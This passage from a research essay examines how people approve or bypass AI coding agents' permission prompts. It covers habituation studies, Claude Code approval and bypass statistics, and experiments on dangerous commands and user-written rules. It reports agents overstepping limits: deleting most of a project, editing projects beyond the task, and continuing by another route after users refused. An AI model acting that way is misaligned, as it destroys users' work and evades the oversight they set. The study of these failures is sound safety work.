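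d′ is worth calculating because the richer interfaces made people both better at telling the requests apart and readier to deny them. If people had kept the d′ of the conventional prompt and only adopted the c of the last interface, unsafe approvals would still have fallen from 55 to about 33 percent, but legitimate approvals would also have fallen, to about 79 percent. So a good part of the improvement may come from caution, although judgement seems to have improved too.

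The experiment was small, with 20 people per interface, and the comparison between the last two interfaces is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimate the difference in unsafe approvals at 7.9 percentage points fewer, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Half of the requests were harmful, which is presumably far more than a normal user sees. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful, the calm reviewer in the toy example would deny 8 of them along with 198 legitimate ones. After denying so many legitimate requests, a reviewer might well start approving more, and their unsafe approval rate would rise even though their ability to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones had not changed.

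### The SSH fingerprint question

One objection is that older ceremonies also contain judgement steps, so the remedies must already work for them. Bella discusses the example of SSH, a program for logging in to another computer over a network. When somebody connects to a computer for the first time, SSH may display a warning that it can't establish the computer's authenticity. It also displays a fingerprint, a string of 32 letters and digits derived from the computer's cryptographic key. The user then has to decide whether to continue.

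"Yes" is the right answer only if the fingerprint belongs to the intended computer and not to an attacker intercepting the connection. To check, the person has to get the true fingerprint another way, such as by phoning the administrator. Bella expects people normally to skip this tedious check and answer "yes" blindly. SSH then stores the fingerprint and stops showing the prompt, so an attack that succeeds once can continue unnoticed.

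The objection is right that judgement steps are nothing new. A person can answer the SSH question every time and still connect to an attacker, just as a reviewer can answer every approval prompt and still let the harm through. But Bella's remedy was to remove the judgement step rather than to help people judge fingerprints better. In Dictatorial City, this configuration of SSH doesn't exist, so nobody faces the question. Similarly, the gate attendant no longer has to make comparisons when a machine makes them instead. Any success Bella has with these cases is therefore no evidence that forcing or attracting people improves their judgement.

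Designers can remove some of an agent's questions as well. If a sandbox has no network access, nobody has to decide whether the agent may send a file to an unfamiliar address. SSH's question could also be removed, because it has a definite answer that a machine could look up. Bella blames the question on the lack of a workable system for certifying keys. With such a system, the computers could check the key without asking the user.

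Other questions about agents depend on what the user meant, which no certificate records. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old branches may or may not want it to delete those on the remote server. (Wang and colleagues go further and argue that human participation is indispensable for now.) A designer can still avoid asking the user, but then either a standing rule has to settle the question in advance or a reviewing model has to infer what the user wanted. Either can get it wrong, and the user may not find out until the branches are gone.

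## Free choice at each prompt: habit and reflexive approval

Users can answer an approval prompt either way, but they nearly always say yes. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of these prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a figure of 97 percent.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex. Researchers had the same worry about browser warnings and phone permissions more than a decade earlier, and they measured how people responded, sometimes at very large scale. People ignored some of those messages and heeded others, and the difference helps in interpreting a 97 percent approval rate.

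### Habituation and the rare-target effect

Habituation is the decline in attention to a signal that recurs, usually without consequence. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a psychological theory from 1970. The first time people see a warning, they form a mental model of it. The next time, the brain unconsciously compares the screen with that model. If the two seem alike, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the screen. If the warning has changed, it doesn't fit the model, so attention returns. Some attention also returns after a period without the warning, because the memory fades.

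This is a problem for approval prompts because a dangerous command appears in the same box as the harmless ones, with the same heading and buttons. The person may have recognised the box and answered it before reading the one line that differs. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 online experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues repeatedly showed people a dialog in quick succession to get them used to it, then changed its contents. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately.

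A separate problem is the rare-target effect, in which people searching for something miss it more often when it seldom appears. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers among those affected, and describes the effect as hard to reduce. It matters most in jobs where a miss has serious consequences. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that well under 1 percent of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks contain a target.

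Much of the effect comes from people becoming less willing to report a target. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when 2 percent of images contain a target rather than 50 percent, people catch fewer targets, raise fewer false alarms and decide faster that nothing is there. In signal detection theory, this reluctance corresponds to a higher criterion c. People also look at fewer objects in each image, so they miss some targets because they never look at them.

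Habituation depends on how often a signal repeats, while the rare-target effect depends on how few requests are harmful. Someone who received a hundred prompts a day, half of them for harmful requests, might habituate to the prompts even though harmful requests weren't rare. Someone who reviews only one request a week may still have learned that requests are always fine. Approval prompts usually have both problems, since they appear often and the requests are usually harmless. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other. For example, a new colour scheme might make people look at the prompt again, but it wouldn't make them expect a harmful request.

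### The browser warnings people heeded

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested the common opinion that people ignore all browser warnings. They used telemetry, the usage data that a browser sends to its maker if the user agrees, to record how users responded to 25,405,944 warnings in Firefox and Chrome, mostly in May and June 2013. They counted only warnings that the user could dismiss, so all of these were free-choice designs in Bella's sense. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the website.

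| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site imitates another to deceive people) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser can't verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people turned back. The common opinion was right only about Chrome's SSL warning.

The warnings also differed in how often they were right. Both browsers based their malware and phishing warnings on a list that Google maintained, and nearly every site on it was dangerous. SSL warnings were much less reliable, because a badly configured server can trigger one as easily as an attacker can. An earlier study found that 20 percent of the thousand most popular SSL sites triggered a false warning for this reason. People seem to have ignored the less reliable warnings more often, which is partly sensible.

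Akhawe and Felt also found a pattern in Chrome's SSL warnings that looks like habituation. The most common warning, for a certificate from an issuer that the browser doesn't trust, made up 56 percent of the total, and people clicked through it 81.8 percent of the time. Warnings for expired certificates made up 17.6 percent, and people clicked through those 57.4 percent of the time. About half of the clicks on untrusted-issuer warnings came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

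This is a correlation, and Akhawe and Felt offer another explanation for part of it. The browser warns about an untrusted issuer on every visit to a site, so regular visitors expect the warning, whereas a certificate expires on a site that used to work, so that warning may surprise them.

A clickthrough rate also depends on how often the software repeats a question. By default, Firefox remembered that a user had accepted a site's certificate, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine somebody who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. This person's clickthrough rate would be 50 percent in Firefox and 90 percent in Chrome. The approval rate for an agent's requests has the same weakness. If a program asks forty times about the same harmless test command, it records forty approvals, though the user may have made only one real decision.

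The telemetry can't show what people were thinking. Someone who clicks through may not have read the warning, or may have read it and concluded that it was a false alarm. There are hints of both. People opened Chrome's "Help me understand" link for only 1.6 percent of SSL warnings, but when Firefox users opened the dialog for accepting a certificate, 21.3 percent of the time they unticked the box that would have made the exception permanent. Akhawe and Felt conclude that at least a minority of people were paying attention. (Their data come only from people who agreed to share it, and the Firefox SSL figure rests on about 11,000 warnings in pre-release versions, so small differences between the browsers may not mean much.)

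### Habits people bring with them

People can also respond out of habit to a dialog they have never seen before. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The versions differed in features such as how politely the dialog asked and whether the button text made clear that the decision was voluntary. Politeness and voluntary wording made people less likely to consent, although research in social psychology suggested that a polite request should win more agreement.

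Böhme and Köpsell found that the more a dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. They think years of licence agreements had trained people to accept. They acknowledge that this explanation is a presumption, but their experiment does show that a dialog's appearance affects how people answer it.

*The Fog of Warnings* finds, through two field experiments and one brain-imaging experiment, that people who have become used to ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings that resemble them. This happens unconsciously, so it may affect even people who can tell the two apart when they think about it. The effect is weaker when warnings look different from notifications or require a different response. A developer who has spent years dismissing similar boxes may therefore approve a new agent's requests by reflex from the first prompt.

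### The Android permissions screen

Android's permissions screen is probably the older case most similar to an approval prompt. In 2011, for about 90 percent of apps, most of them presumably harmless, Android showed users a list of what the app could do, such as read text messages, before installing it. Users could accept the whole list or cancel.

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online, and 17.5 percent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Because people tend to exaggerate how careful they are, the researchers also watched 25 other users install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop. They asked each participant to find and install a shopping coupon app and, once the participant had passed the permissions page, asked what had been on it. Of the 24 who could install apps without help, 4 had looked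 at the permissions, 10 hadn't looked but knew that the page listed them, and 10 didn't know that it did.

Three of the 10 who knew about the permissions said, without being asked, that they used to read them and had stopped. Another participant had once worried about apps that requested the phone's location, but so many requested it that the worry faded. This person still noticed the requests but no longer minded them, which is not quite habituation as Vance and colleagues describe it. Redesigning the page would probably not have brought the worry back.

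Even users who paid attention to permissions could make the wrong decision, because many didn't understand them. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows. Only 8 of 302 people got all three right, and the average score was 21 percent. People who said that they had looked at permissions did somewhat better (30 percent, against 19 percent for the rest), but still badly. Nearly a third of those asked about the permission to place phone calls thought that it let an app charge purchases to their credit card, probably because it appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money".

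### A three-week experiment on habituation

Unlike the researchers in these studies, Vance and colleagues followed the same people long enough to watch a habit develop. They ran two experiments, one in a brain scanner and one on people's own phones.

In the first, each of 15 students lay in the scanner at the same time each day for five days and looked at images of security warnings and ordinary software. They saw each of 40 warnings four times a day, for three seconds at a time, and rated how serious it was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed, for example by turning red or jiggling. While the students watched, the researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements.

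With each repetition, activity fell in the brain's visual processing areas. People's eyes came to rest on an image 9.1 times on average on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. It fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

The second experiment is more useful here because it measured what people did. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students visited an app store that the researchers had secretly built, installed three apps and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had instructions to refuse any app that requested any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had to pass a quiz on the four before starting. They risked losing their course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

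At the start, the students refused 87 percent of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning refused only 55 percent. Students whose warning kept changing its appearance also started at 87 percent but ended at 76 percent.

This is the best evidence in the older literature that habit by itself can undermine a check. The students knew the rule, so the decline can't come from failing to understand it. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so the decline doesn't require a large number of warnings. The rare-target effect is also an unlikely explanation, because 37 percent of the warnings listed a risky permission. Changing the warnings' appearance prevented about two thirds of the drop, as one would expect if people had stopped looking at them. The remaining third may have other causes. For example, nothing bad happened to students who installed risky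 apps, so some may have reasonably concluded that the danger wasn't real.

### Why a 97 percent approval rate proves little

Even in light of this research, the high approval rate for Claude Code doesn't show that developers have stopped looking at the requests. If nearly all the requests were fine, careful developers would also approve most of them.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which the user ought to refuse 10. Three imaginary reviewers go through them:

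| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused (of 10) | Legitimate requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Careful but a bit fussy | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Refuses now and then, never for a good reason | 0 | 30 | 97% |

The second and third reviewers have the same approval rate, but the second stops all of the harm and the third stops none. The perfect reviewer approves more than either.

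In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, and H and F are again the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, then

approval rate = 1 − pH − (1 − p)F

When p is 0.01, a reviewer who goes from catching nothing to catching everything lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. Almost all of the variation comes from F, the false alarms. One can therefore infer very little from an approval rate about how much harm gets through without knowing how many requests were harmful. Nobody has published that number for ordinary Claude Code sessions.

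Developers also press "No" when they want the agent to try something else, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the user saw a danger. Approvals may have risen from 93 to 97 percent because people became less attentive, because the models improved and made fewer requests worth refusing, or because different people were answering the prompts. Anthropic doesn't separate these explanations. It reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything, though a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

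### The experiment with 1,053 testers

A researcher has to know which request is harmful to find out whether people are checking. Anthropic ran a controlled experiment that met this condition and published it in August with the 97 percent figure.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers who believed they were joining a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's automated review.

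The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while automated review blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports that automated review blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people refused 6 that automated review had allowed. The other numbers in the table follow from these by subtraction.

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
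|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The table also shows that people would have added little as a second check. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than automated review stopped alone. If people had caught the 116 commands that the model missed at the same rate as they caught the rest, they would have refused about 17 of them. They refused 6, so the commands that were hard for the model seem to have been hard for people too.

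The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Automated review performed the same regardless of session length. Habituation would produce this pattern, and Vance and colleagues saw a similar one over three weeks rather than a single session.

But the decline explains only a small part of the failure. If the testers had kept up their early refusal rate of 17 percent, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, and still approved a clearly dangerous command 874 times instead of 910. They were approving most of these commands almost from the start, before 50 prompts could have worn them down. They may have brought the habit from other software, formed it within the first few prompts, or had reasons to approve that were unrelated to habit.

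### What the experiment leaves open

One such reason is that the testers had little to lose. A command that would wipe out a real project does no serious harm in a practice environment, and people in a study want to finish the task. Research on browser warnings has had the same problem. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues in which 80 percent of participants clicked through a Firefox SSL warning, and 46 percent of participants later said they had done so because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. In Akhawe and Felt's own field data, users clicked through a similar Firefox warning 33 percent of the time. The wording of the warning had changed, so the setting may not account for the whole gap. Still, developers working on their own code could well refuse more than 13.6 percent of dangerous commands.

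Other features of the experiment have the opposite effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them a little more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach, such as deleting the remote branches, is often harder to spot.

It is also unclear how many of the testers understood the commands. Anthropic's text calls them "professional testers", but a chart caption quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, calls them "paid developers". A software tester may not know what a destructive shell command looks like, and someone who doesn't know will approve it however closely they read. Willison accepts that repeatedly asking people to approve actions is unsafe, but points out that automated review would still have let through 11 percent of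 the commands.

A larger gap is that Anthropic doesn't report the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary commands that the testers refused. It reports only the share of dangerous commands they refused, and nobody can calculate d′, the measure of how well they told the two apart, without both numbers. If they also refused 13.6 percent of the ordinary commands, d′ would be 0 and their refusals would be no better than random. If they refused 3 percent, like Claude Code users in general, d′ would be about 0.78 and c about 1.49, which would mean that they had some ability to recognise danger but were very reluctant to refuse.

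In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where half of the requests were harmful, volunteers who saw a conventional prompt refused 45 percent of the harmful ones, with a d′ of 1.26 and a c of 0.75. If Anthropic's testers were just as good at telling requests apart but had a higher threshold because nearly everything they saw was harmless, a c of about 1.73 would lower the share of harmful requests refused from 45 to 13.6 percent. They would then refuse only about 1 percent of the ordinary prompts. The rare-target effect could therefore account for the whole difference between the two experiments, even if nobody paid less attention. The tasks, people and interfaces were different, so this only shows that the explanation is possible. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the number of prompts and the share of harmful ones independently.

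The fall from 17 to 5 percent is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report randomizing when in a session the dangerous command appeared. If the timing depended on how the session went, the testers who met the command after 50 prompts may have differed from those who met it early. Someone who approves everything immediately gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads each one, so the late group could contain more of the careless testers even if nobody became more careless. Habituation is still a likely explanation, given the older research. A stronger design would assign the command's position in advance and track everyone who stopped before reaching it.

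Anthropic also has some evidence from real Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026. It examined only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4 percent of the sessions in auto mode.

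These were real projects with real stakes, so the result suggests that people approve dangerous commands outside the laboratory too. The comparison between the modes is weaker evidence, because users choose their own mode and their choice may depend on the kind of work they do. Some of the harmful actions under manual approval may also have run under a standing rule, without anyone pressing "Yes" at the time.

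### Does the same failure appear on both sides?

Uncritical approval does carry over to AI agents. Phone users accepted permissions they hadn't read, students installed apps they had been told to refuse, and Claude Code testers approved commands that should have alarmed them. In the two cases where researchers looked at repetition directly, people did worse the more requests they had seen. The cause is less certain for agents, because no experiment has yet separated habituation from the rare-target effect, low stakes or failure to understand the command.

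Of Bella's three kinds of human failure, reflexive approval is closest to error, since the person has a lapse of attention and has neither been deceived nor decided to bypass the check. The fit is imperfect because the designers help cause the lapse by asking so often. The Android users who "used to look" were perhaps closer to deliberately bypassing security, since they seem to have decided that reading the list wasn't worth the trouble.

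Free choice alone doesn't explain the failure either. Firefox's malware warning left people free to continue, yet they turned back more than 90 percent of the time. That warning appeared only when something was almost certainly wrong. An approval prompt appears when no rule already allows or forbids that type of action, whether or not the action is suspicious. This makes it much more like the Android permissions screen, which appeared for 90 percent of apps and which most people learned to skip. Bella puts all three in the same category, but the share of interruptions that turn out to be justified seems to matter most. When that share is low, people have reason to stop reading, and to expect nothing bad when they do read.

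Agent approvals are harder in one respect, because paying attention may not be enough. The students in the app-store experiment could answer correctly just by noticing one of four phrases on a list. A developer who pays full attention to a command may still not know whether the user's request covered it or what the agent changed a minute earlier. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw too few requests to tire them much, but with the conventional prompt they still approved more than half of the harmful ones.

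## Free choice over standing rules: allow-lists, bypass modes and policies

A Claude Code user who is tired of answering approval prompts can write an allow-rule or switch to bypass mode instead. The user is then choosing the approval procedure rather than a single answer, and the effects last longer. A careless rule lets through every matching command until somebody changes it, while a careless "Yes" lets through only one.

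This is closer to getting around security on purpose, Bella's second kind of failure, than to a lapse of attention. Researchers studied such workarounds in offices long before people supervised AI agents.

### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the advantages and disadvantages of complying, for themselves and, as they saw it, for the company. Beautement and colleagues conclude that managers should treat compliance like a financial budget, because a shortage of it limits how well any security measure can work.

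Sasse adds, in the slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, that the burden people perceive matters more than the burden one could measure, and that burdens accumulate across tasks. A reasonable new password rule may therefore fail because employees have already used up their patience on encryption and software updates. The burden includes delays and having to restart interrupted work, as well as effort. Sasse's examples of workarounds include gadgets that jiggle the mouse so that the screen never locks, and passwords written on a whiteboard, which a British railway company showed in its brochure.

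Someone who has run out of patience with a warning still notices it, unlike someone who is habituated to it, but has decided that it isn't worth the trouble. A jiggling red warning would probably make that person more determined to turn it off.

On this account, each approval prompt seems to stop the agent immediately, usually to prevent something that wasn't going to happen anyway. One would expect many users to relax their settings, especially heavy users. Seventeen interviews can't establish how many do, but Anthropic has counted them.

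### Allow-rules and bypass mode in Claude Code

Anthropic published these figures for June 2026, two months before it began making auto mode the default:

- 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for Bash commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
- 62 percent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a Bash command.
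- 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

The 62 percent figure is the least informative because it combines people who turned off prompts for a single command, such as `npm test`, with people who never see a prompt. The 25 percent figure is more worrying, although some of those sessions may have run inside a sandbox, where switching off prompts is much safer.

The content of the allow-rules matters more than their number. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users allow any shell command outright, and that another 43 percent have rules such as `python:*`, which allows every command that begins with "python". Python can delete files, send data over the network and start other programs, so Anthropic regards such a rule as essentially equivalent to allowing everything. It isn't quite clear whether these percentages refer to all active users or only to those who have written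 a rule. Nearly everyone with a rule had given the agent almost complete freedom in the first case, and about half had in the second.

Some of these users probably didn't mean to. A developer who is tired of approving the same Python script may write `python:*` without thinking about what else the rule allows. That would combine two of Bella's failures, since the developer deliberately avoids the prompt but makes an error about how much they have switched off. In auto mode, Claude Code now ignores such broad rules so that commands can't skip the automated review. It doesn't change the settings file, so the rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

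These workarounds also differ from the ones in offices. A mouse-jiggler defeats a control that the employer wanted, whereas bypass mode is an option that the product's maker supplies. A developer working alone puts up with the prompts and would also bear any damage, so turning the prompts off may be a reasonable trade, at least if they understand the risk. If an employee uses bypass mode with the company's database, the company bears the damage.

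### Damage reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. "YOLO mode", from "you only live once", is a nickname for running an agent without approval prompts. The reports cover 13 products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Actual harm occurred in 158 of them, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated impact.

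Zhong and colleagues attributed the causes to the model, the surrounding program or the user's review, and a report could have more than one cause. The model was a cause in 168 reports, the program in 218 and user review in 105. Among those 105, users had approved actions automatically in 80, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for them to decide.

These counts don't show how dangerous bypass mode is without data on how often people work without prompts. The 80 cases make up 28 percent of the reports, which is close to the share of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode, but the two figures cover different products and periods and can't be properly compared. People are also more likely to post about disasters than about uneventful sessions.

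The reports are more useful for showing how people come to switch protection off. One Cursor user wanted the agent to clean up duplicate files, but a setting prevented it from deleting anything. The user turned the setting off, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. The user may have wanted to allow only a few deletions, but the setting could only be on or off. Zhong and colleagues found that rigid policies like this, which are too permissive or too restrictive for the task, contributed to 130 reports. They also found that some programs repeatedly offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, which pushes people to disable the sandbox.

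A related problem with "Don't ask again" is that a user who is thinking about a single edit can approve any number of later ones with the same keypress. In an example from Codex, the user asks it to replace one word in one file. Codex shows a long line of shell code and offers to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place.

### How developers describe their own choices

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

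One interviewee came close to defining the compliance budget when explaining that reviewing everything would defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would read nothing and just test the result.

Some interviewees who gave blanket approval still kept particular tools, credentials or sensitive code off-limits, and half of the survey respondents said they set limits before the agent starts. Eighty-two percent were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where less can go wrong. Twenty-two percent refused blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask each time.

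These are self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, so the share of careful readers is probably too high.

Even a rule that works exactly as written may not express what the user wanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed others, which its permissions allowed but the task didn't call for. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether what it did next respected the refusals. A rule can forbid an action, but the person may have meant to rule out the whole approach, including ways of carrying it out that they hadn't thought of.

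### Yan's experiment with user-written rules

In theory, good standing rules should improve the decisions left to the user. Suppose again that an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. If a rule settles 900 of the harmless ones, the user sees only 100 requests, and 1 in 10 of them is harmful instead of 1 in 100. Both habituation and the rare-target effect should then weaken.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether rules written by users give better protection in practice. The 113 participants were US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, involving a morning inbox, a trip to the airport and some tidying up in the evening. The user's task required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach:

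- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding travel insurance for $12
- buying an airport lounge pass for $25
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages
- posting publicly that the user was travelling

Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or denied every action. In the second, a model had reviewed each action beforehand and either let it run or referred it to the participant. In the third, participants set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

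The table combines Yan's raw results with one line calculated from them, the share of prompts that concerned overreach.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review plus prompts | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that concerned overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
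| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjusting for the action and the order of events, Yan estimates that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95 percent interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but the difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the saving in total time was too uncertain to rely on.

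In the middle column, the reviewing model could not block actions. It referred all seven overreach actions and three required ones to the participants, who approved 46 percent of the overreach. If it had blocked those ten actions instead, no overreach would have gone through, but neither would 3 of the 11 required actions.

### Why the rules didn't help

Participants postponed the decision in most of their rules. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

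Choosing "ask" is understandable for spending, since "never" would have blocked the ride to the airport and "allow" would have permitted the lounge pass. It is harder to explain for private information, where 23 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never", even though both actions in that category were overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate. But people didn't know in advance which actions would come up, and may have wanted to decide case by case.

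The rules determined the outcome of few actions because participants so often chose "ask", but that doesn't explain why this group did worse than people who were also asked about everything. The difference arose at the prompts. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group (seven for each of 35 people), 148 ran. Participants approved 133 of those at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

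A rough calculation separates the effect of the rules from the effect of how people answered prompts. If the rule-writers had approved prompted actions at the same rate as the people who approved each action individually, about 81 of their 199 overreach prompts would have ended in approval. With the 15 overreach actions that the rules allowed automatically, about 96 would have run instead of 148. That would have blocked 61 percent of the overreach, practically the same as with individual approval. So the few rules that decided actions automatically had little net effect, and nearly all of the deficit comes from rule-writers approving prompts more readily.

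Part of this could be a selection effect, since the most cautious people may have chosen "never" and received no prompts, leaving more permissive people to answer. But 31 of the 35 had an "ask" rule for spending, and 19 of them approved the travel insurance. Even if the other four had been asked and all refused, 54 percent of the group would have approved it, compared with 35 percent of those who had to approve every action.

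The rare-target effect doesn't explain it either, because overreach made up a larger share of the rule-writers' prompts, which should have made them more likely to refuse. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already been careful, so they took the prompt as a sign that the rule was working and not as a reason to think. This is a guess, since Yan didn't collect participants' reasons.

Yan concludes that "ask" is less cautious than it looks as a middle option between "allow" and "never", because it leaves all of the protection to a later decision. Yan suggests that the screen should preview the kind of requests an "ask" rule would produce, and that the system could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as one for messages to a particular recipient. Salerno and colleagues give a reason to be wary of learning from repeated approvals, which may reflect fatigue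 or a deadline rather than a settled preference. Yan would have the user confirm the new rule, which is safer than adopting it silently but gives a tired person one more prompt to accept.

### How far to trust the result

Yan at first assigned participants to the three designs at random, but then recruited more people for the rules group alone because it was too small. In the original sample, the rules group had only 16 members after exclusions, while the other two had 34 and 44. The result was similar in that sample, where the rules group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the group that approved every action, though the interval is wide, from 9.8 to 40.2 points.

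The group of 16 is a little odd, because an even random split would rarely produce one that small. If more people gave up on the version that began with writing rules, those who finished may have been unusual, perhaps more eager to finish the task. The later recruits wouldn't fix this, because they had to complete the same version.

Yan classifies an action as overreach if the day's task didn't call for it, but someone offered a lounge pass may simply want one, so approving overreach isn't necessarily a failure. All but four of the 34 people who had to decide on each action allowed the call to the airport, as did all 31 rule-writers who were asked about it. They may well have thought it was a good idea. Without the call, the two groups' approval rates are 32 percent and 61 percent, so the difference remains. No real money or messages were at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. The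 study can't show how people would maintain rules over months, or whether developers, who understand the commands better, would write more decisive ones.

The experiment casts doubt on the assumption that people who are free to write standing rules will use them to restrict the agent. Yan's participants mostly left matters open, and many Claude Code users have written rules that allow nearly everything. But the experiment tested four very broad categories, and a "never" rule did stop every action it covered, so the results don't count against standing rules in general.

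### Do experienced users supervise in a different way?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supports a more favourable view of people who stop approving each action. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 percent of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or has to stop.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed their method of oversight, from checking each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

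This is plausible, and it fits the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 69 percent of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. It would mean that high rates of automatic approval exaggerate how far people have given up. However, 40 percent said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so some evidently do both, perhaps depending on the task.

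The usage data could also have less flattering explanations. Someone who reviews every action can correct the agent by pressing "No" at a prompt, but once the prompts are gone, they have to interrupt it instead. Interruptions could therefore rise without any increase in supervision. Anthropic also reports the two trends separately, so the people who approve automatically may not be the ones who interrupt more.

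Experienced users may differ from new ones in other ways too. Anthropic's data, published on 18 February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have had bolder habits and harder projects from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks would need more human input, and that its default settings at the time pushed beginners towards approving each action. Among Anthropic's own staff, who are not beginners, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while success on the most difficult tasks doubled.

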